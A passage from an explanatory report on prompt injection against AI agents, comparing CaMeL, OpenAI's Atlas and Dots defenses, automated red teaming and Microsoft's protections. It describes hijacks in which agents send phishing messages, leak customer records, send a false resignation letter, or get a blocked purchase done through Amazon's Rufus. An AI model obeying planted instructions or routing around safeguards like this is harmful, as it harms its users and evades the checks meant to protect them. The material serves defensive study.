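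Later that month, according to Willison's *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, Rehberger reported an attack that worked 80% of the time on Opus 5, one of those models. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup. The two sets of results are compatible because Trajectory Labs used 72 prepared scenarios, while Rehberger looked for a new weakness, much as Nasr and colleagues had done with published defenses.

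Rehberger advises people who leave coding agents unattended to run them in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. This is similar to Zenity's advice, but it leaves much of the work to individual developers.

### CaMeL

Most of the hard boundaries described so far take an ability away. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, lets the agent keep its tools but controls how untrusted text can affect their use. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send an invoice to the bookkeeper mentioned in the latest email:

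1. A "privileged" model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program. The program fetches the email, finds the bookkeeper's address and sends the invoice there.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from, so it knows that the address came from an email.
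4. Before sending anything, the software checks the address against the user's security policies. If it isn't a trusted address, the software can ask the user to approve it.

In 2023, Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that, in this design, a malicious email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model's plan would then send the document to the attacker. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to prevent this.

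*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee "control-flow integrity". Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new step. The guarantee doesn't cover the truth or style of what the quarantined model writes, so if the user asked for a summary of the florist's message, the florist could still make the summary rhyme.

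CaMeL has several drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start approving everything. CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests in which it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task.

CaMeL also lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a set of multi-step professional tasks. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve.

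*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a much harsher tradeoff. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defense tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injections, let through 7.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had only about 40 cases. Still, a company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for low-risk work and CaMeL where a single successful attack would be very damaging.

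CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent therefore obeyed an instruction planted in the database and sent job applicants' details to an outsider. The team solved this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their main security test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

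Google says that CaMeL and Willison's two-model design partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks what the agent in its Chrome browser plans to do. Google Cloud says the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action, which keeps it away from most of an attacker's text, and that Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. But the critic is still a model, so its veto is a soft boundary. Chrome's main planning model also reads web pages before deciding what to do next, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads them.

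## What OpenAI and Microsoft say, and how Zenity answers

OpenAI and Microsoft both sell agents that Zenity has hijacked, and both now accept much of Bargury's argument. Neither promises a complete fix for prompt injection. Zenity objects to what they rely on instead and to how much they leave to their customers.

### OpenAI's position from 2025 to 2026

At an OpenAI conference for security researchers in May 2025, Bargury asked Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, how people should deploy agents with dangerous tools if even 99.999% protection wouldn't stop attackers. As Bargury recalls it, Altman said that people should not deploy agents that can do real harm, and that some of OpenAI's research might solve prompt injection completely. Bargury wrote this summary from memory more than 48 hours later and told readers to treat it with caution.

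That October OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can click, type and send messages in the user's own accounts. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, then published a statement calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", which Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey hoped that users would eventually be able to trust the agent like a competent, security-aware colleague. Until then OpenAI would train the model to ignore planted instructions, add overlapping guardrails and block new attacks quickly. Users could run the agent without access to their accounts, and a "Watch Mode" would pause it on sensitive sites if they switched to another tab. Willison tried GitHub and a bank's website, and Watch Mode didn't start on either.

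Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. Bargury had been making the malware comparison for almost two years and welcomed it in a reply, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. But Bargury rejected the remedy, expecting more training and "giant lists of bad prompts" to fail as antivirus software did, because researchers can now automatically generate an endless supply of working prompts. Bargury asks for hard boundaries, such as requiring a person to be involved whenever an agent acts on GitHub, but conceded that a rule covering a whole website would restrict the agent too much and tire its users.

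Willison was more positive about the fast blocking, because OpenAI can watch all its users for signs of a new attack and shorten the time that the attack works. But he doubted that ordinary people ever learned to avoid viruses. His observation that phones have done better because they tightly restrict what software can do supports Bargury's remedy.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This was a retreat from Altman's answer, if Bargury remembered it correctly, although Altman may only have been expressing hope about unfinished research.

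OpenAI moved even closer to Zenity's position in March 2026 with *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. It had found that the most effective attacks now resembled social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. In 2025, outside researchers had reported one such attack that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI said that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss these attacks because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie. It therefore advised designers to limit the damage an attack can do, much as an employer caps the refunds that a customer-service worker can give, knowing that some customers will lie.

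Most of that agrees with Zenity's argument. OpenAI starts from a version of the taint analysis that Bargury described, but avoids having to trace a path through the model by guarding the end of the path, where the agent acts. It still credits training with much of the protection, and reports that most of the data-stealing attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

### Automated red teaming

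Red teaming means attacking one's own product to find its weaknesses. OpenAI built a language model to do this for Atlas and trained it by reinforcement learning, so it learned from its successes and failures. The attacking model drafts a malicious email or web page and submits it to a simulator, which plays out what the Atlas agent would do after reading it. The simulator returns the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacking model revises and resubmits the draft several times before producing a final version. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before criminals do, because criminals can't see the agent's private reasoning.

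In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. After OpenAI trained the agent on similar attacks and adjusted the safeguards around it, Atlas detected the injection.

Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* calls this loop "the right direction" but objects that it covers only what OpenAI has already seen. Later results suggest that the training generalizes beyond that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's own indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. However, Gray Swan collected those attacks months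 before Astra's release, so they were not adapted to the new model.

OpenAI's automated attacker, now called GPT-Red, has also worked outside a simulator. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes how GPT-Red manipulated Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. Vendy canceled an order that a different customer had placed, and priced an item at 50 cents although it was worth over $100.

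OpenAI's best results are for Dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. Dots read new email without waiting for a request, so they read more text from strangers than an ordinary assistant does. OpenAI tested them on 100 simulated inboxes, each with 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks worked. In another test, GPT-Red kept refining a single email in response to what the agent did, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

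Even if the agent handled 100 inboxes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per inbox. The attacks also came from a version of the same system that OpenAI uses to train its models, so the agent had already trained against a similar attacker. Human testers did find weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and in how it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules, retested some of the scenarios and released Dots while still working on "known vulnerabilities". It argued that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation, and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

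OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists other protections for dots: a protected workspace for each agent, rules the user can set, and a separate check before the agent acts. That check is a soft boundary because a second model does much of it.

### The check on links, and what users must do

Training makes hijacks rarer, and OpenAI's check on links limits what a hijacked agent can leak. A website receives the full address a visitor requests, so an attacker can try to make an agent open an address containing the user's private data. The user may not notice, because an agent can load an image or a page in the background.

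OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the defense. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds a list of addresses it finds on the public web. The agent can open any address on the list automatically, because an address that was already public is much less likely to contain something from a private conversation. If an address isn't on the list, the software directs the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening it.

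OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites because a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many false alarms that people learn to click through them. The check it chose is a hard boundary when the lookup alone decides, but once a warning appears, it depends on the user's judgment. The check covers only data in web addresses, so it would not stop a hijacked agent from putting the same data in an email. OpenAI presents it as one layer among several.

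OpenAI's stricter limits are optional. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*, described the Lockdown Mode that Willison welcomed as a feature for the small set of users who might need it. OpenAI offers everyone else advice. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), it told users to stay logged out when a task allows it, read confirmation requests carefully, watch the agent while it works on a bank's site and avoid giving it broad instructions about handling email.

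Zenity Labs accepts the advice but doubts that people will follow it. Many of the tasks that make an AI browser useful, such as sorting support tickets or managing email, require logging in. In Zenity's tests, Atlas only sometimes asked before opening an embedded link. Users may approve such requests by habit, and an attacker who controls the agent may influence what it asks. Willison had made a similar complaint in October, saying it was unfair to burden almost any user with security decisions.

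### Zenity's attack on Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened AI browser its researchers have tested. For instance, Atlas's agent can't reach the computer's files, which was the weakness in Comet. The researchers still hijacked it in two ways. Each attack began when a user asked Atlas to do an ordinary task involving a thread on the social network X, such as signing up for a newsletter, and Atlas read a comment that Zenity had planted there. In one, Atlas sent phishing messages to all the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In the other, the victim paid for an Amazon order addressed to the attacker.

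| Protection in Atlas | Kind of boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for malicious pages | Soft | Caught the first attempt, missed later ones |
| Classifier that looks for prompt injections | Soft | Caught early versions, then failed |
| Check before acting on sensitive sites | Soft | Stopped Atlas at WhatsApp at first, then let it continue |
| Instruction to ask the user before sending messages | Soft | Failed |
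| Block on pressing the final purchase button | Hard | Held, but Atlas got the order placed another way |

The researchers spent a couple of days trying to make Atlas press the purchase button, without success. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the order. Rufus treated Atlas as the customer and placed the order. OpenAI had effectively blocked Atlas from pressing one button, but the user needed it not to spend money. That broader rule is harder to enforce from inside a browser because other companies decide how people can buy things on their sites.

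Zenity reported the attacks on January 11, 2026. On February 17, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was still working to resist them. Zenity writes that there is no patch because "there is no bug to patch". This goes too far, since Zenity also asks for hard limits in code, and Perplexity added such a limit to Comet after a similar report.

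The test shows that all four soft protections could fail together, which matters for defense in depth. But Zenity gives no success rate, and it tested Atlas months before GPT-6 Astra came out. The victim was also logged in to WhatsApp or Amazon while Atlas dealt with strangers' comments, although signing up for a newsletter required neither account. Following OpenAI's advice to use logged-out mode would have prevented both attacks.

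### Microsoft

Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection "an inherent risk" of modern language models in a July post on its defenses. It divides them into probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. This division closely matches Bargury's soft and hard boundaries. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where it can build them.

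Microsoft's probabilistic defenses include carefully written system instructions and Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so the model can recognize it. Nasr and colleagues broke this type of marking with attacks adapted to it. Microsoft also uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages.

Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". Access controls can keep Copilot away from certain files. After Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through web images, Microsoft blocked that route in software, along with some untrusted links. For the remaining risks, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft's researchers also developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, controls how untrusted information flows through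 an agent.

A company that builds its own agents has to do much of this work itself. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells customers to assume that some attacks will succeed, combine both kinds of defense and give agents only brief access to what they need. Customers have to choose the right mix of defenses for each system and accept slower performance, false alarms and ongoing expense.

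Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Defender for Office 365 would look for prompt injections in email and quarantine messages where it identified them with high confidence. The feature is on by default for customers with the more advanced plans. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Defender treats these messages as phishing and removes them before they reach a mailbox, where an assistant could read them. The filter is still a statistical defense, and it doesn't block instructions on a web page.

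In *Inside the Agent Stack*, Salameh describes how Zenity got past the content filters and Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developing agents. Zenity had built a customer-support agent there that read incoming email, looked up the sender's account in Salesforce and forwarded the message to the employee responsible. With the filters bypassed, the agent emailed customer records to the attacker.

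Salameh concludes that prompt injection is "not a vulnerability that we can fix" and recommends Zenity's platform, which blocked the outgoing email in a second demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence against relying on Prompt Shields alone, but Microsoft doesn't recommend that either. The agent had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but it only needed to email colleagues, so limiting its email to company addresses would have stopped this theft without evaluating the message. Salameh says Zenity's platform uses the context of the agent's activity to determine what to block, which sounds closer to a soft boundary.

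### What remains in dispute

OpenAI, Microsoft and Zenity now all expect some prompt injections to succeed, and they all recommend defense in depth. They disagree about how much defenders can rely on guardrails.

The vendors can make a good case for their defenses. Many criminals want a large number of victims at little cost. If a criminal sent an attack to 10,000 agents, there would be 377 victims at a success rate of 3.77%, but 21 at a rate of 0.21%. Those are OpenAI's rates for its own test attacks, so a real campaign would turn out differently, but a reduction on that scale would spare many people and could make some attacks unprofitable. Fast patching also helps, because OpenAI can respond to a new attack by updating its monitors or model for everyone, without waiting for users to install anything. Bargury's description of fast blocking as a "PR strategy" understates its value.

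Fast blocking protects the first victim much less than later ones. Bargury's objection is strongest when an attacker wants one particular company's records and is willing to keep rewriting an email to get them. A guardrail that is good enough for an agent that sorts newsletters may be far too weak for an agent that can access the payroll.

Deciding which capabilities to ship is therefore a security decision. Bargury recalls Altman advising against deploying agents that can do real harm, and OpenAI has since released two products that can send messages for their users. OpenAI describes Atlas's agent as powerful and a larger target for attackers. Zenity doesn't tell companies to avoid agents either, and its business depends on companies using them. It wants vendors to limit in code what an agent can do with a user's accounts, so that safety depends less on the user choosing the right setting.

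Microsoft and Bargury also mean different things by "fixed". Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data. By that standard, blocking the leak fixes the flaw even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. Microsoft also says it looks for variants of each reported attack. Bargury uses a stricter standard and so credited Microsoft's Copilot Studio fix only with stopping one injection.

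In a later post about companies that hid self-promoting instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft said that several behaviors people had reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot. This claim would be more convincing if Microsoft let outsiders attack the repaired product and publish how often they succeeded.

Customers also need to know when a flaw has been fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan stole access keys by hijacking coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. GitHub first called its flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid Guan $500. None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that scanning tools use to find vulnerable software. Customers who stayed on an older version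 may never have learned they needed to update.
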